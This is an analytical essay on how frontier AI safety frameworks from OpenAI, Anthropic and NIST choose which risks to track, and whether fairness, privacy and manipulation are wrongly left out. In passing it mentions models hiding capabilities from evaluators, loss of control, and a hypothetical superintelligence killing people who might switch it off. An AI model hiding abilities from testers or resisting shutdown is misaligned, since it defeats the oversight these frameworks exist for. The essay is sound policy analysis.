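- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario in the area would cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or through that kind of actor.
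- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Every definition except that of "net new" contains the words "severe harm", so on a strict reading, a harm below OpenAI's threshold for severity fails four of the five criteria. The table below considers size only in the severity row, to show what the other criteria would exclude by themselves.

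| Criterion | Novice helped to make a biological weapon | Hiring screen that marks down one group | Private facts inferred about millions | Sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Measurable | Meets, through proxies | Arguable | Meets | Meets |
| Severe | Meets | Fails | Arguable | Probably fails |
| Net new | Meets | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
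| Instantaneous or irremediable | Meets | Probably fails | Meets | Meets |

The case of a novice making a biological weapon meets all five criteria, but some only with qualifications. OpenAI tests its models on five stages of making such a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including questions about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. The tests measure knowledge and tool use, but they can't show whether a real novice would succeed. States built biological weapons long before AI, so the outcome is net new only because OpenAI's definition considers who causes it, and beginners had not built them. Many attacks with known agents would kill far fewer than thousands of people, but the case still counts as severe because OpenAI requires only one plausible scenario above the severity threshold.

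The hiring screen meets the criteria least well, for the same reasons as the model that marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. The harm is severe enough only if one adds together the lost wages of a great many people. It is new only in scale, and employers could correct it while it builds up. A developer can compare a model's scores for pairs of résumés that differ only in a name, but this may not satisfy OpenAI's criterion for measurability, which concerns abilities, because bias is a tendency. Results on the test pairs also may not match what happens with an employer's real applicants.

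For the third case, suppose a model works out from ordinary social media posts which of several million people are gay. Researchers could measure this ability with posts from volunteers who have disclosed their sexual orientation. Advertisers and data brokers were profiling people well before 2021, but a general model might make such guesses so cheaply that the outcome counts as new because of its lower cost. The harm is irremediable, since nobody can make an employer or a government forget what it has learned. Its severity depends on who holds the list. An advertiser might cause embarrassment, while a government that imprisons gay people could cause grave injury to thousands. If one plausible scenario that is severe enough suffices for biological weapons, it should suffice here, and an advocate could argue that mass inference passes the whole test.

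AI-generated sexual images of real people come close to meeting the criteria. A developer can test for them, and the harm is quick and irremediable, since a victim cannot retrieve the copies. Face-swapping software existed in 2021 but took more skill to use, so a schoolboy who can now make such an image in a minute is a new kind of perpetrator, much like the novice in the weapons case. It is less clear whether the harm is severe enough, because OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether "grave injury" includes psychological injury. If it does, a model that produced images of tens of thousands of people might meet the threshold, but OpenAI probably meant physical injury.

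The severity criterion therefore explains most of these exclusions. Without it, OpenAI would struggle to explain why it does not track sexual images, and perhaps mass inference, though the hiring screen would probably still be excluded. Difficulty of measurement explains little in these three cases but matters elsewhere. Nobody doubts the severity of nuclear weapons, but OpenAI moved them to its untracked Research Categories because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting.

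OpenAI's threshold for catastrophic harm is high even by the standards of disaster planning. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a precedent, classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. OpenAI's figures are at least twice as high for deaths and roughly ten times as high for damage. Its criteria also consider only whether a risk is plausible, not how likely it is. The Forum wants companies to allocate resources according to both likelihood and impact, which could mean doing more work on a common, moderate harm than on a remote disaster.

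OpenAI has also been more flexible about severity where it is especially worried. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI abilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", without describing a particular event that would kill thousands. This leniency is reasonable because a company that can no longer keep up with its own models may lose its protection against every other danger. But it shows that OpenAI uses judgment in applying the criteria, and it could use the same judgment to include privacy risks.

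### The removal and return of persuasion

Persuasion is a good test of the criteria because OpenAI applied them to a risk it was already tracking. Until April 2025, the company assessed before release whether a model could manipulate people, for example by producing effective propaganda or helping to swing an election. It stopped doing so with the second version of the framework, Goldman and Kahn reported in Fortune (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). The change was easy to miss, and in August 2026 Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas.

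OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria for inclusion in its framework, without specifying which one it failed, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed instead to other measures. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports technical standards and state laws for tracing where AI-generated content comes from.

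Persuasion most likely failed on measurement or severity. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision on grounds of measurement, saying that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But this does not distinguish persuasion from biology, where the knowledge that helps someone make a drug may also help someone make a weapon.

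Critics replied that the decision ignored who might be persuaded. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and two other research organizations, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, people who know little about AI, or those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

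Radsch's objection is about dangers to particular people, and OpenAI could accept everything she says and still reply that its framework covers only harm to thousands. Bogen's objection is harder to answer because it concerns whether OpenAI is consistent with its own earlier judgment. If persuasion was worth tracking when models were weak, OpenAI needed to explain what it had learned since, and its explanation was brief.

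Anthropic had also left persuasion out, but for a different reason. In its March 2025 policy, it recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to this reasoning in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster. They argue that a company may set a risk aside if it can support a claim that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated figure, and that poor understanding of the risk does not support such a claim. Their argument applies equally to a measurability criterion, which leaves out a danger because nobody can test for it yet, however large it may be.

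OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 under the name of harmful manipulation, including it in the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. This was not certain a year earlier, when OpenAI was revising its own framework and some Members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft of the EU's code of practice had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

OpenAI again covers manipulation, but less fully than weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from those three risks but does not yet do so for manipulation, and it has set no comparable risk tiers for it. The law has therefore changed which risks OpenAI covers but has not yet led it to set a threshold for manipulation. This fits the company's view that monitoring after release will do more to address manipulation than testing in advance. It also shows that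 leaving manipulation out in 2025 was a choice, since OpenAI could write the risk into a framework once it had a legal reason to, and could have kept it there with weaker measures in the meantime.

### Who is in a position to judge fairness

The remaining arguments concern fairness more than privacy. One is that fairness depends partly on how a model is used, which the deployer knows but the developer usually does not when deciding whether to release it. If a release condition should cover only what the developer can judge at that point, fairness checks belong with the deployer.

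Much of the case for limiting a framework to catastrophic risk is right. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts frontier AI with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use. A developer can hardly test its model on every decision a customer might hand it, but it can pass duties to its customers instead. Under changes that took effect in November 2026, Anthropic requires a human with the authority to review and change its model's recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial uses, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*.

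The weak point is the assumption about release conditions. The risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon also depends on who uses it and how, and the developer doesn't know in advance which customers intend to kill. The developer deals with this by writing a scenario about an attacker with certain skills and resources, then testing whether the model would help that person. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place ...". He was not discussing fairness, but a developer could test for it in the same way, with a scenario about an ordinary employer who uses the model to screen résumés.

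The deployer also knows more than the developer only in some respects. An employer who hires ten people a year has too few cases to detect that a model scores one group slightly lower, whereas the developer can run a hundred thousand pairs of test résumés in an afternoon. A human reviewer does not solve this problem, because she sees one application at a time and the bias shows only across many. If the fault is in the model, each customer would have to discover it separately.

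The argument establishes that a developer cannot guarantee fair hiring and that a policy requiring such a guarantee would be foolish, but it does not justify doing no testing. The developer can measure the model's share of the bias before release, so NIST's view that developers and deployers share responsibility fits better than leaving the whole problem to the customer.

### Thresholds and contested measures

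A second argument is that a stop-or-go rule for release is a good tool for weapons risks but a bad one for discrimination. Such a rule works best if the developer can state it in advance and different assessors would reach the same answer. This seems possible for dangerous abilities, since a model either can or cannot guide a beginner through a procedure. It is not possible for fairness because people disagree about how to measure it.

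People disagree about what makes a hiring screen fair, and it can be impossible to meet all their standards at once. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer's records suggest that 50 of the men and 30 of the women would do the work well. A screen that picks exactly those 80 people makes no mistakes by the employer's standard, but it advances half of the men and fewer than a third of the women. A screen that advances 40 men and 40 women treats the groups equally in that respect, but it must turn away at least 10 men who would do well and advance at least 10 women who would not. If the employer's records reflect years of biased appraisals, people can also dispute which decisions were mistakes. A developer that made one of these measures a condition of release would be settling a political question for all of its customers.

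The objection is that capability thresholds are less exact than the argument supposes. OpenAI bases its decisions on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, and it first acted on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Anthropic admits that it cannot say in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Collman and colleagues accuse Anthropic of overselling its thresholds. A low test score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that the testers failed to find it, or that the model hid it.

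Reaching a threshold also does not always prevent a release. A commentary on the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, observed that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In November 2026 the company gave a few approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical-rated model that specializes in finding software flaws and writing attacks on them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model had helped produce working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The release may have been a good decision, since the customers are supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. But OpenAI made that decision by weighing safeguards, users and benefits, and people who make the threshold argument treat this kind of reasoning as a problem when the subject is fairness.

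Experts may argue about how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but they agree that less help is safer. In the hiring example, they disagree about which of the two results is better, which is a sound objection to a single pass mark for fairness.

The argument from contested measures is much weaker against other kinds of condition. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations now center on requiring developers to make a strong argument for safety, and it has moved away from fixed levels because nobody can specify them well enough. A fairness condition could similarly require the developer to test the model with matched résumés, publish the results on several measures and explain why it considers them acceptable. Nobody would have to agree on one measure beforehand, although a determined company could satisfy such a rule with a poor explanation, as it could with Anthropic's rule on catastrophe.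 The argument hardly applies to sexual images, because a tester can usually tell whether the model produced one.

### The danger of diluting weak commitments

The strongest argument against a broader framework is that it could dilute the conditions on catastrophic risk. Stopping work on a model is expensive, and a company will accept the cost only if it happens rarely and for a reason that everyone in the company takes seriously. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. If findings about bias, privacy and poor explanations could also stop a release, managers would have a motive to make every condition easier to meet, which might weaken the conditions on weapons too.

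SaferAI's low scores for the frameworks suggest that the existing commitments are already too weak to dilute. Collman and colleagues reached a similar verdict after reviewing five frameworks, including OpenAI's first version and Anthropic's policy of March 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, and none included a process for estimating probabilities, although NASA often publishes its estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure. They also found that Anthropic had removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Their review predates the current versions, but Anthropic has since dropped its unconditional promise to pause as well.

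Yet these critics want frameworks to cover more risks. They object that companies list only the dangers they understand, and they want an estimate of total risk that includes threats nobody has thought of. They would add super-persuasion (manipulation by AI far beyond human ability) long before fair hiring, so they are not allies of the advocates for fairness. But their complaint does not support the idea that a short list keeps a company honest, because a narrow framework can still leave out much of the catastrophic risk it is supposed to address.

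The record of the two companies does not show that a narrow scope protects commitments either. Anthropic weakened its promise in a policy that already covered only catastrophic risks, and it cited competition as its reason. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks and, in the same revision, allowed itself to relax its safeguards for the remaining ones if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change publicly and remaining more protective than the other developer. This does not disprove the dilution argument, because commitments in a longer document might have been weakened even more, but it suggests that commercial pressure has more influence than the number of topics.

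Some of the competition for resources is also less direct than the argument implies. Hiring a specialist in employment testing need not take anything from a specialist in pathogens, because they do different jobs. But both need senior managers' attention and time before a launch. A separate document with its own staff and milder consequences would reduce that conflict. For instance, a biased result might block a model's sale to recruiters without delaying its release to everyone else.

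The developers have already accepted separate documents where the law requires them, and the results give some reason for caution. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, that Anthropic supplemented its main policy with a weaker compliance framework that contains nothing binding on the models the company uses internally. A company that moved fairness into a separate document could likewise keep its catastrophic thresholds intact but promise very little in the new document.

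## The case that the omissions are a gap

Most critics of the frameworks' narrow scope agree that catastrophic risks deserve special treatment, but they worry about the risks that developers leave out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, warns that companies may neglect the hazards of today's AI by concentrating on the misuse of advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities. Sorting risks by what a model can do also leaves out long-term effects such as large-scale discrimination and the deterioration of democratic norms, which lets the industry avoid accountability for them.

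Risk-management scholars at Oxford have raised related objections, as have the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and AlgorithmWatch, a European human rights organization. The critics make five arguments, some much stronger than others.

### The weakest characteristic

NIST holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as a system's weakest characteristics. Frontier frameworks set no thresholds for fairness or the handling of personal information, so a model can stay below every threshold while nobody knows how well it does on either. If both premises are true, a model that passes every test for catastrophic risk may still be untrustworthy.

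Suppose a hospital buys a model to decide which discharged patients need a follow-up call. The developer has established that the model can't help a novice make a virus, but the hospital still doesn't know whether it underrates the symptoms of patients who write in poor English or will mention one patient's diagnosis to another. NIST wants deployment decisions to rest on an assessment of the trustworthiness characteristics in context, alongside risks, costs and benefits, with input from a broad set of interested parties. A pass under a frontier framework supplies only part of what that decision requires.

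More capability testing would not cover the omitted characteristics. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that criteria based on capabilities "remain poorly suited" to risks that a model's performance does not reveal by itself, such as risks to fundamental rights. For example, testing whether a model knows how to grow a bacterium does not show whether a welfare office will use the model to cut off benefits to people who have no means of appeal.

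Developers can reply that they never promised the frameworks would certify trustworthiness. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, wrote *Scaling AI Safely* in response to a NIST request for comments when the frameworks were less than a year old. The paper calls their restriction to catastrophic risk an important limitation, but notes that developers tend to have other "trustworthy AI" policies for existing harms. NIST's principle also applies to a system in its context of use, and an unreleased model could be used in many contexts. The case that the omissions are a gap therefore shows that passing a framework's checks doesn't make a model trustworthy in general. It counts against a developer only if no other check covers the remaining characteristics before release.

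Another reply is that harms to rights do not fit the usual way of calculating risk, which combines a harm's severity with its likelihood. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. There is no such agreed figure for wrongly rejected tenants. Ziosi and colleagues report that some scholars see serious conceptual and practical difficulties in expressing such harms in risk management terms.

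The frontier frameworks face the same difficulty. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk instead of stating its likelihood and severity. A company that accepts scores on a biology test as a proxy for the risk of mass death could also accept a difference in error rates between groups as a proxy for discrimination. Some researchers have already proposed thresholds for discrimination, toxicity and deception, and others want panels that include the public to help set them.

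### Failures that only the developer can repair

A deployer can correct many of a model's faults by filtering its outputs, giving it instructions, training it further or having a person check its decisions. But some faults come from the data on which the developer originally trained the model, which the deployer cannot change.

Memorized personal data is the clearest case. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, surveys harms that include users extracting private information from a model's training data. Suppose the data includes a leaked list of a clinic's patients. A bank that builds a chatbot on the model has never seen the list, so it doesn't know which names to block. The model's developer could have searched the data for medical records before training, or tested whether the finished model repeats them.

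Developers also control a model's default behavior, which is what it does when a customer hasn't instructed it otherwise. Customers can override a default only if they notice it. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers write detailed specifications of how a model should behave, which guide technical staff and the people who label training data. They note concerns that the companies' interest in profit and the limited diversity of their teams may skew the values developers choose.

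These facts show that the developer has control, but showing that it has a duty requires a further premise. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), a Berkeley guide to applying the AI RMF to general-purpose models, supplies one. Under the guide, each organization should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. The guide describes model providers as "uniquely positioned" to anticipate what may happen when other companies connect a model to tools and build products on it.

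The duty matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Barrett and colleagues observe that the developer then cannot shut down the systems that other people build with those weights. If the model has memorized the clinic's list, every copy has too, and the developer's only good chance to deal with the problem was before release.

Under the same rule, however, deployers also have duties. A landlord chooses the score below which a screening program rejects a tenant, and the developer may never learn what it is. The argument from control therefore supports a short list of duties for the developer, such as auditing training data, testing for memorization and checking default behavior. It does not show that those duties belong in the same document as thresholds for nerve agents, since a developer could perform all of them under a privacy policy.

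Ziosi and colleagues say that frontier AI blurs the roles of developer and deployer, because some firms both build models and provide services based on them. OpenAI, for example, both develops the models behind ChatGPT and deploys ChatGPT itself, so for that product it has no customer to whom it could leave the question of fairness. Opponents of the argument tend to assume that developer and deployer are different companies. Even when several companies do share the work, there is no standard way to list who depends on whom. As a result, problems can go unnoticed where one company's component meets another's, and a privacy fault there may be no company's responsibility.

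### From company policy to law and audit

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) explains how the AI RMF, which is voluntary, could acquire legal force. Courts or insurers may expect a company to show reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care, and governments sometimes make such "soft law" binding by ordering an industry to comply with a particular standard. Critics of the frontier frameworks fear that company policies will gain legal force in the same way, and that laws and audits will then omit the risks the companies left out.

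The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives this fear some support. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticizes the code for leaving fundamental rights off its list of four "specified" systemic risks, although providers must still consider rights when they look for further risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks. This suggests that the code's drafters copied the companies but does not prove it, since the drafters may have reached the same list by the same reasoning. The law has also influenced company frameworks, as when OpenAI brought manipulation back into one because of its legal duties.

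Audits might repeat the omissions, depending on which questions assessors ask. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they justify excluding risks. One developer that lists at-scale discrimination as a hazard scored 10 percent on this criterion because it gave no reason for leaving out loss of control and automated AI research. An assessor could apply the same criterion to a company that omits discrimination without explanation. But assessors have to decide which omissions need explaining, and if they start from the risks that most frameworks list, they will notice a missing cyber threshold sooner than a missing test for bias.

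The Federation of American Scientists says the frameworks could also reduce the pressure on governments to regulate at all, by making developers look safety-conscious, and could lead policymakers to rely too heavily on companies to police themselves. This would weaken protection against both catastrophic risks and discrimination.

The main weakness of the argument is that the law on discrimination and privacy predates frontier AI and does not depend on it. Barrett and colleagues list existing rules on data protection, discrimination, privacy and copyright among those most relevant to models trained on large parts of the internet. An employer that discriminates against women in hiring breaks the law whatever OpenAI's framework contains. The more plausible loss is narrower. Lawmakers who model legislation on the frameworks may never require developers to test for bias before release, which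 would leave the employer to answer for a fault it could not see.

### The competition for attention

Another argument is that if the word "safety" attracts money, staff and political attention, and companies reserve it for catastrophes, people who work on other harms will have less of all three.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, AI Now Institute, 2025) accuses AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing the established methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with vaguer ones. It argues that these groups have taken over decisions about how much risk society should bear, which belong to a democratic process. The paper is mainly about the military use of AI, where it argues that the new vocabulary has lowered standards. It is therefore stronger evidence about who sets the thresholds than about fairness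 in hiring.

The British government devoted its AI Safety Summit of November 2023 to frontier risks. In *AI Safety Summit*, AlgorithmWatch grants that there is nothing wrong with considering new risks, but argues that the choice of subject affects "who gets attention, and consequently who gets power". Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, had defended the focus by saying that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. AlgorithmWatch replied that many well-funded organizations, often connected to leading technology companies, were already doing it.

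People who care about fairness disagree on whether to count it as part of safety. *What Is AI Safety?* counts research on discrimination, fairness and privacy as safety research, and Ziosi and colleagues include biased outputs that deepen inequality among the safety risks of frontier AI. NIST uses "safe" more narrowly and lists fairness as a separate characteristic. On NIST's usage, a safety framework that omits fairness is accurately named, but it would be a mistake to assume that a safe system is therefore trustworthy.

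There is little evidence that the two kinds of work compete. The mechanism the critics describe is plausible, but confirming it would require, for example, comparing the number of people a company employs on fairness before and after it adopted a framework, or tracing grants that moved from one subject to the other. The Federation of American Scientists has noted that programs on AI trustworthiness receive only a small part of the National Science Foundation's spending on AI research. This shows that money for the subject is scarce, but not that research on catastrophe took it.

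There is also evidence against this. When OpenAI's framework was new, the team responsible for it worked alongside another team that dealt with misuse of current products such as ChatGPT. The Federation also thinks that thorough testing for catastrophic misuse may uncover lesser problems. OpenAI has since dissolved the team that ran the framework, so funding for work on catastrophic risk isn't guaranteed either. Work on catastrophic risk and work on other risks probably still compete for senior managers' time, but nobody has shown how large the effect is.

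### Risks that no single model causes

The Federation of American Scientists considers the frameworks net-positive and wants more companies to adopt them, but objects that they handle structural risks poorly. These risks come from the way many AI systems interact across society. The Federation compares them to climate change, in which the sea level rises because of many companies' combined emissions, not any single company's. One company's promise about its own models is ill suited to addressing such risks.

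In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh traces part of the problem to definitions. The paper examines the first version of Anthropic's policy, which counted only devastation that a model "directly caused" and that would not have occurred without it. A test that looks for one model as the direct cause would miss an attack that combines several models that each passed their tests, perhaps using one to map a network and another to write the code that breaks into it. It would also miss indirect contributions, such as AI setting off an arms race between states that ends in war.

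Developers have partly answered this criticism. Anthropic's current policy defines catastrophic risk by the kind of harm, and the test in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is whether a model could "materially contribute" to a disaster, which allows for other causes. But their capability thresholds still apply to one model at a time.

A related difficulty is that developers often measure only the additional risk a new model brings. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers measure it against different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can rise without anyone detecting it. Suppose a company ignores any increase of 5 percent or less in how often its models reveal personal data. Ten successive models could each pass with a 5 percent increase over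 the last, and the rate would then be 63 percent higher than at the start.

A fixed baseline would solve that problem within one company but would do little about the combined effect of many companies. The Federation proposes public policy as the remedy, because governments can set rules for everyone and enforce them. Its objection is therefore a reason not to rely on company frameworks alone, but only a weak reason to make them longer. If each developer added its own fairness policy, those policies would still not address the effect of most employers in a city using one of three similar models.

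### Separate documents under one system

Many of these critics could accept a separate framework for catastrophic risk as long as something connects it to the rest of a company's work. Kasirzadeh wants developers to revise their frameworks, to complement them with others, and to make them part of regulation. She also wants a way to hold a developer responsible if it rates a dangerous model as safe. The Federation says that developers can and should deal with present and future risks at the same time. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, published in Tech Policy Press, members of the Berkeley team call for mandatory standards that are "rights-respecting and safety-related", with criteria for unacceptable risk and regulators who have the authority and resources to enforce them.

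This position eases the dilution problem, but it requires the same senior people to see the findings on both bias and catastrophic risk before they approve a release. Otherwise, managers may act on one of the separate documents and only file the other.

### The reverse complaint and the Berkeley profile

The fullest attempt at a joint system began in 2022 with the opposite complaint, when Barrett and colleagues objected that NIST was doing too little about catastrophic risk. The draft AI RMF encouraged organizations to think about risks to whole societies, but it treated the largest of these mainly as a challenge for the framework and gave little detailed guidance on them. NIST was open to covering the subject but had limited resources and wanted steps that companies could follow.

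The Berkeley researchers therefore drafted guidance in pieces small enough for NIST to insert into the first version of the AI RMF. They showed how to look for unintended uses and misuses, and they took an existing NIST scale for rating the size of an impact and added factors that could lead to catastrophe. They also included guidance on human rights, which they saw as compatible with work on catastrophic risk. Catastrophes often harm disadvantaged people most, so preventing one can also prevent an unfair outcome. They left larger projects for later, including a separate guide for general-purpose AI, which they eventually wrote as the Berkeley profile.

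The profile places both sets of risks under the AI RMF's four functions. The table gives examples of the profile's guidance for developers.

| Function | Catastrophic risk | Fairness, privacy and rights |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Plan regular checks for dangerous weapons knowledge and offensive cyber abilities | Let people refuse uses of their data; provide redress to people the system harms |
| Map | Look for possible weapons misuse, harmful manipulation and loss of control | Identify foreseeable effects on fundamental rights and on vulnerable groups |
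| Measure | Use expert attackers to search for dangerous abilities | Assess explainability, privacy and bias |
| Manage | Release a model in stages before publishing its weights | Consider effects on rights in the same decision on whether to proceed |

Under "map", the profile lists correlated bias among the factors that could make an impact severe or catastrophic, along with weapons and loss of control. Bias is correlated when many systems built on the same model make the same mistake, so an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer is likely to be rejected by the next. Under the profile, developers should also track important risks that they cannot yet measure, whereas under OpenAI's criteria a risk must be measurable to get a threshold.

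The profile's minimum requirements are less balanced than its full text. Barrett and colleagues set high-priority steps as the baseline for any developer. These include identifying effects on fundamental rights and considering them when deciding whether to proceed, but not the specific assessments of privacy and bias. A developer could meet the minimum without testing for bias, although it would have to document which characteristics it chose not to measure. The profile is also voluntary and does not give all the guidance a particular industry might need.

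Berkeley has continued to extend the approach, including to AI agents, which can make decisions and pursue their own goals. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reported in February on Berkeley's 67-page companion profile for agents.

### What the Oxford comparison recommends

The Berkeley profile adds catastrophic risk to NIST's framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the developers' frameworks and examines what developers could learn from older industries. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including general ones, one specific to AI and one for medical devices.

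A frontier framework typically opens with a fixed list of risks to assess, while a standard sets out a procedure for finding risks. That procedure has to cover the sources of risk, the possible effects on individuals, communities and vulnerable groups, and the limits of what the organization knows. A maker of self-driving cars that followed it would consider pedestrians, taxi drivers and disabled passengers before deciding which dangers mattered most. Several developers call their assessments "holistic", but Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies do not clearly explain what the word means in practice.

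The standards also have weaknesses. They were designed for AI systems with particular applications, and the bodies that issue them may take five years or more to review one. The frontier frameworks are quicker to change and contain useful features that the standards rarely have, such as early warning signs that trigger deeper testing. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two. A developer would keep its thresholds but explain how each one relates to the severity and likelihood of harm. It would also describe how it searches for new risks, report which outside experts or stakeholders took part and what they contributed, and publish its criteria for deciding which risks are in scope.

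The last recommendation would not by itself add fairness to a framework. Ziosi and colleagues suggest plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy as example criteria, and these are nearly the same as OpenAI's. A company could publish such a list, apply it honestly and still exclude discrimination. The recommendation would have more effect combined with the broad search that the standards require, because the company would have to identify the harm before excluding it. OpenAI, for example, would first record that a model may mark down mothers who return to work, and then explain why that risk belongs in another document and who is responsible for it there.

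## Whether harms spread over many people can be catastrophic

Much of the case for narrow frameworks depends on assuming that unfair decisions and lost privacy are not severe enough to count as catastrophic. Both are usually dispersed harms, meaning that each person loses a little and only the total is large. But dispersed harms might leave a society too weak to withstand some other shock. They might also fall repeatedly on the same people, or add up to more harm than a disaster would cause.

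### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt. In the standard example, a superintelligent system with the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources and kills the people who might switch it off. An accumulative catastrophe results from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

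Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Personalized propaganda and fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and profiling systems single out some groups for unjust treatment. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society can survive any one of these problems alone.

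Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts stop essential services and crash already unstable financial markets. People who no longer trust the news or their governments start rioting, which slows the repairs. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilization may never recover.

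Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it is realistic, and she wants regulators to monitor for early warning signs. But she says researchers still need to develop methods for calculating how small risks combine, so her account does not show how likely such a collapse is.

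The story also has a weakness as an argument for broader frontier frameworks. A cyberattack on power grids triggers the collapse, and the frameworks already cover such attacks, as well as pathogens. A developer that kept its models from helping with the attack might prevent the collapse without testing for bias. Discrimination plays a small part in the story, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. Surveillance and manipulation matter more because they destroy the trust people need in an emergency.

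Her argument does show that the severity of a disaster depends partly on the condition of the society it hits. She warns of a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social and catastrophic risks leave gaps where harms can build up unnoticed. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, combined with central oversight of the most advanced AI. A developer's own framework could contribute to this system but not replace it.

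### How one model can reject the same person everywhere

Dispersed harm can also become concentrated when employers that share a model all reject the same applicant, through the correlated bias that the Berkeley profile describes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) called this situation "monoculture" and noted the concern that it could lock particular applicants out of a whole market.

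Suppose ten employers each reject half of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, about one applicant will be rejected by all ten. If they all use one model with the same criteria, 500 will. Each employer rejects 50 percent of applicants in both cases, so an employer that checks only its own rejection rate will not notice the difference.

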